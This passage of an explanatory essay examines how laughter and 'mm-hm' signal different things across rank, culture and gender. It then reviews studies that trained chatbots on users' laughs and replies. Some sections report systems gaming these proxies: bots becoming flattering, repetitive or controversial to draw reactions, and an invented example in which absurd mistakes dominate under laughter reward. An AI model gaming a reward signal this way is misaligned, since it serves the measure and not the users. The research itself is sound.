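Rank affects the sound of a laugh as well. Association for Psychological Science's *Laughter Conveys Social Status* describes Oveis and colleagues' study of an American student fraternity. Established members produced more "dominant" laughs (louder, higher and more varied in tone) than new members still on trial. A program that took loud, unrestrained laughter for real amusement would therefore tend to count senior members' laughs as real more often than new members' laughs.

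In job interviews, the more powerful person often decides when to laugh, so an applicant's laugh may reveal little about how funny they found the joke. In *Interviewer laughs*, Glenn (2010) found that interviewers routinely invite laughter and applicants laugh along. Applicants have good reason to join in. In another set of interviews, recruiters tended to give better evaluations when applicants had shared a laugh that the recruiter started, and worse ones when applicants had laughed alone.

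In *Laughter as a patient's resource*, Haakana (2001) found that in Finnish primary care the patient was typically the one who laughed, many times at delicate moments, and the doctor mostly didn't join in. Suppose a man laughs as he admits that he stopped taking his tablets. If the doctor laughed too, she might seem to be mocking him, or to think that the tablets don't matter. Not laughing is considerate here, as it was when the Danish radio host didn't laugh at Lisbeth's joke about losing her treatment.

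Rank doesn't determine who laughs, though. In prenatal genetic counselling at a Hong Kong hospital, the staff laughed more than the patients, and the patients usually laughed along. *Laughter in medical interaction* (Haakana, 2002) discusses how conversation analysts can use such counts. A lopsided count can show that something needs explaining, but an analyst has to look at the individual laughs to find out what.

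### "Mm-hm" in another language

Listeners' habits also vary with language. Clancy, Thompson and colleagues (1996), in *The conversational use of reactive tokens in English, Japanese, and Mandarin*, found that speakers of the three languages differed in which short responses they favoured, how often they gave them and where they placed them. Mandarin speakers gave the fewest. White (1989), in *Backchannels across cultures*, found that, in English conversations, Japanese listeners gave backchannels far more often than Midwestern Americans.

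The size of the gap depends on whether one counts total backchannels or backchannels per word heard. *A cross-cultural examination of the backchannel behavior of Japanese and Americans* (Cutrone, 2014) analysed three minutes from the middle of each of 30 filmed conversations, in which a different Japanese student talked in English with one of three American exchange students. The Japanese students averaged 42 backchannels and the Americans 10. But the Americans did most of the talking, so they had much less to respond to. The Japanese students gave a backchannel about every 6.5 words they heard and the Americans about every 7.4, a difference of about 14%.

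Cutrone then played parts of the recordings back and asked the students what they had been thinking. The Japanese students reported 139 moments when they hadn't understood their partner. In 98 of them (71%), they still gave a response that signalled "go on", understanding, agreement or sympathy. The Americans reported 11 such moments and never responded that way. Some of the Japanese students said they were afraid of looking stupid, while others said they wanted to keep the atmosphere pleasant or needed time to translate. The Japanese students also laughed more, perhaps from nerves.

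Ten other Americans watched the recordings. The more backchannels a Japanese student gave, the more these observers thought the student was showing understanding. But the three Americans in the conversations all wanted more varied reactions. One, Jerry, said that if he announced he had won a million dollars, he would want to hear "wow" rather than see a little nod.

In Cutrone's *A case study examining backchannels in conversations between Japanese–British dyads* (2005), the eight Britons tended to take frequent backchannels as interruptions and signs of impatience, whereas the ten Americans in White's study had taken them as signs of interest and encouragement. Cutrone suggests that the two nationalities may interpret backchannels differently. With so few people, the contrast could just as easily come from individual taste, and the three Americans in his later study disagreed among themselves.

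Culture may not be the main reason for the 71% either. The Japanese students were struggling with a foreign language, while the Americans were speaking their own. Americans who had to hold a half-hour conversation in Japanese might nod just as often.

### Saying yes to the police

In a police interview, a misread "yes" can help convict someone. In *Judicial understandings of Aboriginality and language use*, Eades (2016) describes a strong tendency among Aboriginal Australians to say yes to a question whether or not they agree, or even understand. The sociologist Kenneth Liberman wrote about this "gratuitous concurrence" in the 1980s, and descriptions of it go back to the mid-1800s. Eades stresses that not every Aboriginal person does it.

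Suppose a suspect says yes to 95% of true suggestions and 85% of false ones (the numbers are invented). He is then only about 1.1 times as likely to say yes to a true suggestion as to a false one. A no is much more informative, because he is three times as likely to say no to a false suggestion as to a true one.

Silence can mislead the police too. According to Eades, people in many Western societies assume that an interviewee who pauses for more than about a second has nothing to say or is inventing an answer. In much Aboriginal conversation, such a pause is normal and useful. An officer who fills it with another yes-or-no question may only get another yes. *The case for Condren* (Eades, 1993) analyses one police interview and concludes that an Aboriginal man's alleged confession to murder rested on a misreading of how he answered questions.

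The courts have tried to address the problem since at least 1976, when Justice Forster of the Northern Territory issued guidelines in *R v Anunga*. According to the Australian Law Reform Commission's *The Need for Special Protection of Aboriginal Suspects*, he drew on his own observation and on evidence from numerous cases. Under the guidelines, a suspect who isn't fluent in English should have an interpreter, and someone he trusts should sit with him. Officers should ask him to explain the right to silence in his own words, and avoid questions that suggest an answer. They should keep looking for other evidence even after a confession.

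In 2012, detectives in Western Australia ignored most of this advice. The Corruption and Crime Commission's *Report on Operation Aviemore* (2015) describes how they investigated the death of Joshua Warneke, who had been found dead in Broome two years earlier. They flew to Kiwirrkurra, a remote desert community, to question Gene Gibson, who had been 18 when Warneke died. Gibson's first language was Pintupi, and he spoke only basic English.

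The detectives treated Gibson as a witness, so they didn't caution him, and they questioned him for nearly three hours without recording it. They switched on a camera only after he had admitted to an assault. An older male relative sat in to support him, but also translated in a language the detectives couldn't follow and pressed him to answer. Gibson's lawyer told the detectives by phone that she had advised him not to take part, but they carried on. The next day a senior detective in Broome offered to find an interpreter, and the officer in charge declined.

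In 2014 Justice Hall refused to admit the interviews as evidence. He ruled that Gibson hadn't taken part voluntarily and hadn't understood his right to silence. He thought Gibson might have misunderstood the questions, been unable to express himself in English, or given "false answers in order to appear agreeable". Gratuitous concurrence was therefore only one possible reason to doubt the confession. Gibson still pleaded guilty to manslaughter and received a sentence of seven and a half years. The state's Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in 2017. Eades argues in *Communicating the Right to Silence to Aboriginal Suspects* that Hall's decision matters for other suspects too.

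Judges can also step in during a trial. Dean Mildren, a judge in the Northern Territory from 1991 to 2013, stopped lawyers from asking Aboriginal witnesses leading questions, such as "You saw him, didn't you?", when the witnesses were too likely to agree. He also told juries how Aboriginal ways of using English could cause misunderstandings. In 1995 a Queensland commission asked him and Eades to draft a standard version of these directions. They used words such as "many" and "may" throughout so that jurors wouldn't apply it to every Aboriginal witness.

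Judges still have to decide which witnesses need this protection. In *Stack v WA* (2004), the trial judge stopped the defence from asking an 18-year-old Aboriginal witness from Perth leading questions. The appeal court overturned the conviction by two votes to one because it thought the defence should have been allowed to ask them. The judges noted that the witness spoke no Aboriginal language, and two of them cited passages where he disagreed with the lawyer, sometimes "vigorously".

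Eades objects that someone who speaks no Aboriginal language can still have learned Aboriginal ways of conversing, so the judges should have asked whom the man grew up with and spent his time with. His disagreements seem more relevant than either fact. They show that he didn't agree to everything, though he could still have said yes to some suggestions he didn't accept.

Explicit feedback has the same weakness. When someone says yes to most questions, their "yes" to "Does that solve your problem?" is poor evidence that it does. "What will you do now?" is harder to answer by just agreeing.

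### Women's and men's "mm-hm"

In 1982 the anthropologists Daniel Maltz and Ruth Borker proposed that American women say "mm-hm" to mean "I'm listening" and men say it to mean "I agree". They traced the difference to childhood, when girls and boys mostly play apart and learn different rules for friendly talk. Their proposal would explain two familiar complaints. A man takes a woman's steady "mm-hm" for agreement and is surprised when she objects, while a woman whose partner rarely says it thinks he isn't listening.

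Maltz and Borker drew on others' research and did not test the idea themselves. As a strict rule it is wrong, because men also use "mm-hm" just to let someone go on, as did the radio host whose "mm hm" showed a caller that he had missed the point. There could still be an average difference, but power may account for some of it. *Sex and Power in Interaction* (Kollock, Blumstein and Schwartz, 1985) studied same-sex and different-sex couples and found that when one partner had more power, that partner gave fewer backchannels.

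Later research has also questioned the broader idea that women and men belong to different conversational cultures. In *The Myth of Gender Cultures*, MacGeorge and colleagues (2004) found that women and men were far more alike than different in how they comforted others and responded to comfort. This weakens the theory behind Maltz and Borker's proposal but doesn't directly refute the proposal, because the study didn't examine "mm-hm".

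Women and men may also give a cue at different rates but mean the same thing by it. Among McFarland and colleagues' speed daters, women laughed more, but laughter clearly predicted a yes only for men. The gap between the estimates for men and women could be due to chance, so this result doesn't show that a man's laugh means more than a woman's.

### Paying for every laugh

In an example with invented numbers, a developer trains a chatbot by giving it one point of reward for each laugh. Half the users laugh readily, at 20% of the replies they approve of and 10% of the others. The other half laugh at 10% of the replies they approve of and 5% of the others. In both groups, a laugh is twice as likely when the user approves (a likelihood ratio of 2), so it is equally good evidence of approval from either group. The chatbot gives each group 1,000 long explanations and 1,000 short answers, and each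 group approves of 60% of the replies it gets.

| | Long explanations | Short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals from frequent laughers | 750 | 450 |
| Approvals from rare laughers | 400 | 800 |
| **All approvals** | **1,150** | **1,250** |
| Laughs from frequent laughers | 175 | 145 |
| Laughs from rare laughers | 70 | 90 |
| **All laughs** | **245** | **235** |

Short answers get more approval, but long explanations get more laughs, so training that rewards laughter would favour long explanations. Frequent laughers provide two-thirds of the reward, so their preference determines the result even though the other group cares more about the difference.

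The developer could compare each person's laughter with their own baseline, meaning how often they usually laugh. Dividing by the baseline makes a rare laugher's laugh count double, so short answers score 325 and long explanations 315. Subtracting the baseline would still favor long explanations, because they draw 15 more laughs than usual from the frequent laughers and only 10 fewer from the rare laughers.

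Dividing by a personal baseline works here because the groups are equally satisfied overall and a laugh has the same likelihood ratio in both. If the rare laughers laughed less because the chatbot served them badly, dividing would scale up their few laughs and make them look as satisfied as everyone else. A personal baseline can help show which replies suit someone better than usual, but not whether the usual replies are good.

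A baseline also can't correct for a cue that means something different from some people. Suppose the rare laughers laugh when they are uneasy, at 5% of the replies they approve of and 10% of the rest. They would then laugh at 80 long explanations and only 60 short answers, though they much prefer the short ones. Giving their laughs extra weight would make the reward worse. There is also little to learn from someone who says yes to nearly everything, because their answers hardly vary.

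Baselines also change with the setting. If a developer worked out an employee's baseline from her chats with friends, her polite laughter at a manager's jokes would look like unusual delight. The developer would need a separate baseline for each setting, and most people's records may be too short for that. Someone who hasn't laughed in their first ten conversations has a baseline of zero, so the developer can't express their later laughter as a multiple of it.

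## What are people doing when they laugh at a machine?

In recordings, people talking to a chatbot often laugh because it has said something odd, and often for the benefit of someone else in the room. Their laughter may therefore not be a more honest verdict on what they have heard than laughter between people, even though they lack some of the motives that make the latter hard to interpret. A chatbot can't hire anyone, for example, and it doesn't take offence when nobody laughs at its joke.

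Some robot designers have nevertheless treated laughter as a good sign. *Detection of social signals for recognizing engagement in human-robot interaction* (2017) describes a program meant to judge how engaged a person is in a conversation with a robot. Earlier projects used smiles, but detecting them reliably requires a camera. This robot already had microphones, so the designers used laughter instead. Their evidence that laughter indicates engagement came from outside annotators, not from the people who laughed.

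### Ten minutes with Alexa

*Linguistic patterning of laughter in human-socialbot interactions* (Perkins Booker, Cohn and Zellou, 2024) studied when people laugh at a talking machine. In 2021, 76 students at the University of California, Davis opened Amazon's Alexa app at home, said "Alexa, let's chat", and recorded ten minutes of conversation. The app connected each student to one of several "socialbots". University teams had built these programs for an Amazon competition to make small talk about films, sports or animals, and the bots never laughed.

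Thirty-three of the students never laughed either. The other 43 laughed 136 times, about three times each, and nobody laughed more than ten times. The paper cites a study of friendly conversations between people in which each person averaged 5.8 laughs in ten minutes, and another in which speed daters averaged 21 in five minutes. Researchers count laughs differently, so these comparisons are rough, but the students clearly didn't laugh much.

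The researchers sorted the laughs by what had just happened. Sixty-nine followed an odd remark by the bot that a person might also have made. Of these, 48 came after remarks that were inappropriate at that point in the conversation, 14 after the bot implied that it was human, for instance by mentioning that it went to school, and 6 after an abrupt change of topic. The paper's breakdown omits one of the 69. The other 67 laughs came in five other situations, including jokes, mistimed replies, the end of the conversation and the student's own remarks.

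Two students who chatted with bots laughed at moments they described as failures. One bot began a joke by asking, "What is a dog's favorite food?" The student guessed "Meat?" and the bot answered, "Meat is a great name for a dog." The student laughed, and later wrote that the misunderstanding had made the conversation awkward. Another bot, in the middle of a chat about sports, announced that a team competing for a prize had built it. The student said the conversation was a bit hard to follow, laughed, and afterwards complained of "a lot of errors".

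So about half the laughs followed a blunder. But these figures, like Provine's count, leave out remarks that nobody laughed at, so they don't show how likely a blunder was to make someone laugh.

Perkins Booker and colleagues also report that students laughed much less at mistakes only a machine would make, such as a mispronunciation or a misheard word. They suggest that people expect a machine to make such mistakes and so find them less funny. But part of the difference comes from how the researchers sorted the laughs. They recorded a mistake as social awkwardness if a student was likely to see it that way, even if faulty speech recognition had caused it.

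The laughs lasted 0.79 seconds on average, and 100 of the 136 were under a second, whereas averages in large collections of laughter between people range from 1.65 to 3.5 seconds. Of the laughs that followed odd remarks, 83% were under a second, compared with 64% of the rest, though a statistical test found no clear difference in length between the situations. Sixty laughs (44%) were unvoiced, meaning breathy or snorted, without the ringing sound of the vocal cords, although the abstract describes the laughter as largely "unvoiced". Another 54 were voiced, and in the other 22 cases the student laughed while speaking.

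### Laughs and ratings

After the conversation, each student rated the bot from 0 to 100 on three scales. Among the students who laughed, the number of laughs had no clear link with what the results section calls satisfaction (p = 0.3) or with how creepy the bot seemed (p = 0.9). The link with how human it seemed fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). Including the 33 students who hadn't laughed barely changed the results.

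This is some evidence against using laughter as a score, but it isn't strong. By a standard calculation, a study of 43 people has a good chance of detecting a correlation only if it is about 0.4 or higher, and a study of 76 people only if it is about 0.3 or higher. Studies of this size could easily miss a modest link, like the one between men's laughter and their decisions in speed dating. The methods section also describes the "satisfaction" scale as running from "not engaging" to "engaging", and a student could find a bot engaging without being satisfied with it, for example because it was so bad.

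Leaving out the people who never laughed can also hide differences between groups. The paper finds no evidence that women and men laughed at different rates, because women made up about two-thirds of the laughers and produced about two-thirds of the laughs. But among all participants, 28 of the 42 women (67%) laughed at least once, compared with 14 of the 33 men (42%). That gap is close to the usual threshold for statistical significance, so it may or may not be real.

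In a second experiment, 25 other students listened to 56 of the laughs without the surrounding conversation and rated how positive, excited and fake each one sounded. The researchers had expected long, voiced laughs to sound more positive, as they had in earlier studies of laughter between people, but neither length nor voicing made a clear difference. The listeners did rate the more positive laughs as more excited and less fake, so they weren't answering at random.

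The test was least suited to unvoiced laughs, the kind that mattered most. The researchers had to discard laughs that were too short or noisy to recognise and those that overlapped with Alexa's voice. Only ten of the remaining laughs were unvoiced. A listener who heard the "Meat" laugh alone also could not have known about the dog.

### Laughing to reject an answer

Maraev, Bernardy and Howes (2021), in *Non-humorous use of laughter in spoken dialogue systems*, propose that a machine should often treat a laugh as a sign that it has misunderstood. Speech systems mishear words or answer the wrong question, and the irrelevant reply can make people laugh. In one of their examples, a man asks a virtual assistant named Diana what money is. It replies, "I am Diana, a virtual interlocutor", and the audience laughs.

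A laugh can stand in for the word "no". Maraev and colleagues cite a press conference at which a journalist asked the footballer Manuel Neuer whether playing with three defenders was also an option. His team had just struggled with that formation, and Neuer answered with a brief laugh. A program that counted laughter as approval would misread his answer as an endorsement.

Their paper is a design proposal that draws on role-play between people, published examples and invented ones. It doesn't measure how often users laugh at a misunderstanding. People also laugh after an error for more than one reason. In the role-play, callers asked an operator for phone numbers over a noisy line. One operator laughed as she said she could hardly hear and would have to start again. She was softening an awkward request, not rejecting what the caller had said.

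If some laughs are complaints, a machine needs to tell them apart from the others. Tahon and Devillers (2015), in *Laughter detection for on-line human-robot interaction*, attempted this for Nao, a small humanoid robot. People listened to Nao tell jokes or acted out emotions for it to recognise. According to Perkins Booker and colleagues, the recordings contained 140 positive laughs and 117 negative ones, so nearly half were negative even though Nao told jokes. The positive laughs averaged 1.88 seconds and the negative ones 0.99 seconds.

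The difference in length doesn't transfer well from one collection to another. In a second collection, in which people acted out emotions in imagined situations, positive laughs averaged only 1.12 seconds. A program whose cutoff was midway between the first collection's two averages, at about 1.4 seconds, would classify a typical positive laugh from the second as negative.

Tahon and Devillers used a wider range of sound measurements and still had trouble with negative laughs. They scored their program with the F-measure, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of real cases it finds. The best score was 64.5% for positive laughs and 28.5% for negative ones. They planned to use the number of positive laughs to help measure how engaged the user was, so any negative laugh the program mistook for a positive one would count as engagement.

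The kind of laugh also depends on the setting. For *Smile and Laughter in Human-Machine Interaction*, Soury and Devillers (2014) recorded adults playing games with a machine that tried to make them laugh. According to a summary by Perkins Booker and colleagues, people gave mostly amused laughs while watching videos. Embarrassed laughs were much more common when they repeated tongue twisters with a Nao robot, probably because they were laughing at their own stumbles.

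People who type to a chatbot can reject an answer in plain words. In the master's thesis *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, Erdal (2025) analysed 24 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT. All the users had noticed that the chatbot was wrong. Some corrected it from their own knowledge, some tested it with questions whose answers they already knew, and others complained or asked whether it had made something up.

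The thesis's title quotes a user who wanted the driver page for a laptop and kept getting bad links. The "mister" might be a joke, but the message begins with "wrong again". Erdal found these conversations by searching for statements of trouble and for repeated apologies from the chatbot, so people who laughed at a mistake and closed the window would not appear. The thesis therefore shows what users can say when they pursue an error, but not how many users pursue one.

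### Laughing with the other people in the room

The students in California were asked to record themselves talking to a bot, whereas a voice assistant at home often has several people around it. *Fart Gags and Prudish Machines* (Vanzan, Bedir and colleagues, 2025) studied recordings of families who had recently started using one. According to the University of Gothenburg's *Laughter reveals how we use AI at home*, people laughed when Alexa misunderstood a command, said something unexpected or seemed too prudish to answer. They laughed with one another, and almost never with Alexa as they might with a person. They did so to show that they had understood the same thing, to manage their irritation or to play.

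In the one case where a person laughed while alone with the device, Vanzan and colleagues concluded that the laugh was mainly meant to attract someone in the next room. They also tried to sort the laughs into categories used by earlier researchers, such as reactions to errors and reactions to jokes, but found that many belonged in several at once.

Children behaved similarly with Aibo, Sony's robot dog. *On Laughter and Speech-Laugh, Based on Observations of Child-Robot Interaction* (2019) found laughter in 237 of the children's turns. About 46% of those turns were addressed to the robot, mostly as commands, and the rest weren't part of any interaction with it.

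Detecting laughter more accurately won't show a developer whether a machine's reply was useful. Suppose Rosa asks a smart speaker to set a timer for her eggs, and it starts playing a song called "Eggs". Ben laughs at her expression, and she laughs because he did. The device's log would contain two genuine, happy laughs directly after its reply, even though the speaker hadn't set the timer.

### When the machine laughs back

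In October 2026 the payments company Block presented Dessa, a speech model that listens while it talks. Croucher (2026), in *The robotic voice was a safety feature. Now it's gone*, reports that Dessa laughs mid-sentence and murmurs while the other person speaks. Block trained it only on recorded human conversation and has so far released a research preview with hand-picked demonstrations.

In November, Nuance Labs' *Meet Emma, the First Nuplex Persona* (2026) introduced an on-screen character whose face reacts while the user is talking. The company compared the timing of Emma's replies to 1,785 questions with the timing of the people who had answered the same questions in real conversations. Emma's timing overlapped with theirs by 89%, compared with 35% for the next closest system. The overlap measures how human Emma's timing is, but it doesn't measure how people react to it.

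A system that laughs can change the reactions a developer hopes to measure. In *Analysis of Engagement and User Experience with a Laughter Responsive Social Robot*, Türker, Buçinca and colleagues had 20 pairs of people play a quiz with a robot head. For half the pairs, the robot answered laughter with a laugh, or with a smile if it was speaking. People gave this version more short responses, mostly laughs and smiles, especially in the second half of the game. They also found it more responsive to their mood.

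But people who played with the laughing robot didn't clearly like the interaction more. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated their liking for it at 1.50, compared with 1.40 for the others, and how entertaining it was at 1.65, compared with 1.45. Neither difference was statistically significant. Both versions scored so high that there was little room for improvement, and Türker and colleagues think the novelty of talking to a robot pleased nearly everyone. Still, someone counting laughs and smiles would have found a clear winner, which the users' own ratings didn't show. The players also turned to each other when something amused them, particularly after a wrong answer, and so missed the robot's attempts to catch their eye.

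A machine's laughter can also affect people's ratings. *Laugh-aware virtual agent and its impact on user amusement* describes an on-screen character that laughed along with people as they watched a film clip. In preliminary results, people who watched with the character felt more amused and rated the clip as funnier. Ludusan and Wagner (2025), in *Laughter use by virtual agents increases task success*, showed people an estate agent presenting a flat to a client. Viewers were more likely to recommend the flat when a virtual agent laughed than when it didn't. A human agent's laughter had no such effect, perhaps because it sounded less natural than real laughter.

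The agent's laugh did not make the flat any better. Likewise, if a chatbot laughs as it gives advice, people may rate the advice more highly because they enjoyed talking to it. However, the participants in this experiment were watching someone else's conversation, and a client who had to pay a deposit might be less swayed by a laugh.

### Adding and removing "haha"

In text, a returned laugh can have the opposite effect. In *Influencing laughter with AI-mediated communication* (2021), Mills, Gregoromichelaki and colleagues had pairs of students chat through an app that secretly altered their messages. In the first two experiments, the students compared inkblots to decide whether they were looking at the same one. In the last two, they debated whom to throw out of a sinking hot-air balloon. The table shows how each change affected the laughter people typed themselves.

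| What the app did | Altered pairs | Unaltered pairs | Messages in which people typed "haha" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added "haha" at random, about 21 times per person | 33 | 34 | No clear change |
| Added "haha" at random, three or four times per person | 26 | 34 | No clear change |
| Added "lol" at random, three or four times per person | 18 | 34 | Fell from 2.5% to 1.3% |
| Added "haha" to the reply after a real "haha" | 30 | 34 | Fell from 10.9% to 7.3% |
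| Removed every "haha" | 17 | 10 | No clear change |

People who saw more typed laughter never produced more of it, as they should have if it were contagious. None of the changes had a clear effect on how positive their messages were, either. The best evidence of any effect comes from one experiment, in which people whose laughs seemed to get a laugh in return laughed less than the others (p = 0.006). Mills and colleagues suggest that people don't need to repeat an invitation to laugh once someone has accepted it. The evidence for the "lol" result is weaker (p = 0.03), because the researchers made dozens of comparisons and a few would reach that level by chance.

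When the app removed every "haha", some people still laughed together. One student wrote that he was trying to think of another way to save everyone, "But I don't know how haha". His partner's reply began with "Haha yeah". Neither saw the other's laugh, so the situation was apparently enough to make both of them type one.

These students all believed they were chatting with another person, and they might have reacted differently to a "haha" from a chatbot. But if the main result carries over, a chatbot that returned its users' laughs would get fewer of them. A developer who counted laughs would conclude that people liked it less, though nothing in the students' messages suggested a worse mood. In the quiz with the robot head, by contrast, people laughed and smiled more when the machine laughed back. A machine's laughter may therefore affect the count differently when people are speaking than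 when they are typing.

A machine's laughter could also make its users' laughter a weaker sign of approval. In an invented example, users of a voice system that never laughs approve of 60% of its replies. They laugh after 6% of the replies they approve of and 4% of the others, a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so a laugh raises the chance that the user approved from 60% to 69%. The developer then makes the system laugh during one reply in ten, and users politely join in half the time, whatever they think of the reply. They now laugh after 10.4% of the replies they approve of and 8.6% of the others. Laughs per 1,000 replies rise from 52 to about 97, while approval stays the same. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.2, and a laugh raises the chance that the user approved only to 64%.

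### Which findings may not carry over

The low rate of laughter in the Alexa study is the finding most likely to change. Perkins Booker and colleagues offer two explanations. People may have learned that machines don't laugh back and so didn't bother to laugh, or they may have matched the bot's lack of laughter as they would a solemn person's. If they were matching the bot, a system like Dessa should draw more laughter from the first conversation. If they were acting on a learned habit, laughter should increase more slowly, as people get used to machines that respond. The laughs may have been short for the same reasons.

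The share of laughs that follow blunders may change too. Students complained that the bots of 2021 often lost track of the conversation, and a system that follows it better will make fewer odd remarks for people to laugh at. Other kinds of uneasy laughter could take their place. Nuance Labs reports that the first people to meet Emma found the experience amazing and a little unsettling, often at the same time. Someone who feels both might well laugh, and neither they nor the developer could easily tell which feeling the laugh expressed.

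The finding that families laugh at Alexa but not with it also comes from a device that did not laugh along. People could laugh with a system that laughs at the right moment. They may then begin to treat it as if it had feelings to protect, and laugh at its weak jokes as they would at a friend's. This laughter would be warmer than the short laughs in the Alexa study, but it would also be polite, and so no easier to interpret than laughter between people.

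Rosa and Ben's laughter over the eggs doesn't depend on whether the speaker can laugh. When other people are in the room, a microphone will pick up laughs meant for them.

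## What happened when AI systems were trained on people's reactions?

Since the late 2010s, developers have trained chatbots to draw laughs, replies and hearts from users, and a robot to make people laugh and smile. Several of these systems got more of the reaction they were trained to get. But people didn't always like them better, and some systems apparently got the reaction by flattering or provoking people.

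### One point for every "ha"

In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues set up a website where people could chat with more than 40 chatbots. These bots were far weaker than current ones and had learned to talk from film dialogue and Reddit. The researchers saved 14,232 exchanges and scored the users' reactions. A program measured laughter by counting each "ha" in the user's reply. Other scores measured how positive the reply sounded, how many words it contained and how long the conversation lasted.

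The paper's wording suggests that the program searched for the letters "ha" literally. If so, it also found them in "what" and "that", and the message "What? That hasn't helped" would have earned the bot as much reward as "hahaha".

The researchers used the scores to train new bots on the saved conversations. The new bots couldn't try anything out on live users until training was over, so the researchers could check them for offensive language first. But a bot that learns only from old conversations can badly overrate a sentence that nobody has ever reacted to. To discourage strange sentences, the researchers subtracted a penalty from the reward:

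objective = average reward / *c* − drift from the original bot

The drift is a standard measure called Kullback–Leibler divergence. Each reply the new bot writes has a value, which is the logarithm of how many times more likely the new bot is to write it than the original bot was. The drift is the average of these values, and it is zero if the two bots behave identically. A smaller *c* gives the reward more weight relative to the drift.

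Without the penalty, a bot trained on all the scores combined asked a question in every message, because questions also earned reward. It filled each message to the 30-word limit with phrases such as "where did you say to me?" With the penalty, the bots wrote more readable sentences and became more polite and more cheerful.

The researchers then trained eight bots, each on one score, and paid online workers to chat with them and rate them from 1 to 7. The bot trained on laughter received a quality rating of 1.96, compared with 2.47 for the one trained on positive replies. Users could also vote individual messages up or down, and the laughter bot received the worst votes of the eight.

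It had become the most supportive and cheerful of the bots rather than a joke teller, with phrases like "you're not alone" and "happy for you". Users rated it nearly as high for empathy as the top-scoring bot, but gave it the lowest marks for variety and for relevance to what they had said.

Jaques, Shen and colleagues repeated the work with 45,179 exchanges in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (2020). This time they first compared 30 possible scores with users' votes. Laughter passed this test because users laughed more in response to messages they voted up, but conversation length failed.

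The table shows quality ratings and votes from both years. Votes are in standard deviations above or below the average. The researchers started from a different original bot each year, so only comparisons within a year are fair.

| What earned the reward | Quality, 2019 | Votes, 2019 | Quality, 2020 | Votes, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive replies from users | 2.47 | +0.09 | 2.60 | +0.04 |
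| Users' laughter | 1.96 | −0.15 | 2.53 | +0.06 |
| Users' votes | 2.14 | −0.03 | 2.53 | −0.05 |
| Nothing (the original bot) | 3.11 | +0.19 | 2.65 | +0.27 |

In 2020 the laughter bot did no better than the original bot, which had no training on reactions. The gap of 0.12 is well within the margin of error of about half a point for each bot. In 2019 the laughter bot was more than a point behind.

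In another result from 2020, users' reactions and ratings diverged more clearly. Bots trained on a mixture of eight scores, including laughter, drew more laughs and more positive replies than the original bot. Yet users rated one of them only 1.98 for quality, and it totaled 11.3 over five rating scales, compared with 16.0 for the original. Half of the mixture rewarded features of the bot's own messages, such as asking questions, so the low ratings can't be attributed to laughter alone.

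Jaques and colleagues suspect that the bots had too little data and kept repeating a few lines that had gotten good reactions before. This would also explain why the bot trained on votes did so poorly. The experiments therefore show only that neither laughter nor votes improved on the original bot, not that laughter is the worse reward.

The researchers nevertheless argue that reactions are a better source of reward than votes because they are more frequent. Users seldom voted even when instructed to, whereas a program can estimate how positive every reply is. The 2019 ratings support this argument for positive replies, though the difference in 2020 was tiny. The argument is weaker for laughter, which Jaques and colleagues call "an extremely rare event". Collecting more laughs also doesn't help if people mostly type "haha" to be polite.

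### From a good sign to a bad target

Laughter was correlated with upvotes in the 2020 data but still worked poorly as a reward. An example with invented numbers shows how both can be true. Suppose a chatbot gives four kinds of reply.

| Kind of reply | Replies per 1,000 | Users approve | Users laugh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain useful answer | 500 | 70% | 5% |
| Useful answer with a joke | 300 | 80% | 20% |
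| Dull mistake | 180 | 10% | 0% |
| Absurd mistake | 20 | 5% | 50% |

Within each kind of reply, users laugh equally often whether or not they approve. Over all 1,000 replies, though, they laugh at 10.8% of the ones they approve of and 7.4% of the rest. The likelihood ratio is about 1.5, so a researcher would be right to conclude from these data that a laugh is a modest sign of approval.

The developer now gives one point of reward for each laugh and subtracts the same penalty for drift. If training can change only how often the chatbot gives each kind of reply, the best possible result follows a formula:

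new share of a kind = original share × exp(laugh rate / *c*), scaled so that the shares add up to 100%

| Weight on laughter | Absurd mistakes | Replies that get a laugh | Replies that users approve of |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 10% | 61% |
| Light (*c* = 0.4) | 5% | 12% | 62% |
| Medium (*c* = 0.2) | 13% | 17% | 60% |
| Heavy (*c* = 0.1) | 48% | 32% | 41% |

A little training helps, because the chatbot adds more jokes to its useful answers. But absurd mistakes get the most laughs, so they come to dominate its replies as the developer puts more weight on laughter. The researcher's check was right that laughter and approval were linked in the original data, where these mistakes were too rare to spoil the link, but training made them common.

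The penalty for drift slows this down, but it applies to welcome and unwelcome changes alike. A penalty high enough to prevent the absurd mistakes also prevents most of the extra jokes.

### Picking the reply most likely to get an answer

Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, had far more data: 3.1 million messages that Meta's chatbot BlenderBot had sent to the public. They trained a separate program to read a conversation and a possible reply, and predict whether the user would react in a certain way. BlenderBot, which they left unchanged, then wrote 20 possible replies, and the program picked the one with the best prediction.

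The researchers trained a separate program to pick replies for each reaction they wanted to test. Crowdworkers compared the picked replies with BlenderBot's ordinary ones. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the picked replies won minus the percentage they lost. The researchers used GPT-3.5, a language model, to judge whether replies were controversial, unfriendly or insincere, and its answers matched their own more than 90% of the time.

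| Reaction predicted | Wins minus losses | Controversial | Unfriendly | Insincere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary replies) | – | 17% | 9% | 20% |
| The user answers at all | −1 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 21% |
| The user answers with 20 words or more | +12 | 17% | 12.5% | 20% |
| The user answers joyfully, with 5 words or more | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6% | 22.5% |

Picking replies that users were likely to answer did not make the replies more popular, and more of them were controversial. Pang and colleagues suggest that controversial messages may provoke people into writing back one more time. Picking replies that were likely to get a joyful response made them more popular and halved the rate of controversial messages.

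Each percentage comes from 200 replies. The rise in controversy from 17% to 24.5% could be chance (p = 0.06), while the fall to 8.5% is clearer (p = 0.01), according to a simple test that treats the sets of replies as independent. The comparison for "answers at all" is the least certain of the preference results, because the researchers stopped after 100 comparisons when they saw no promising lead.

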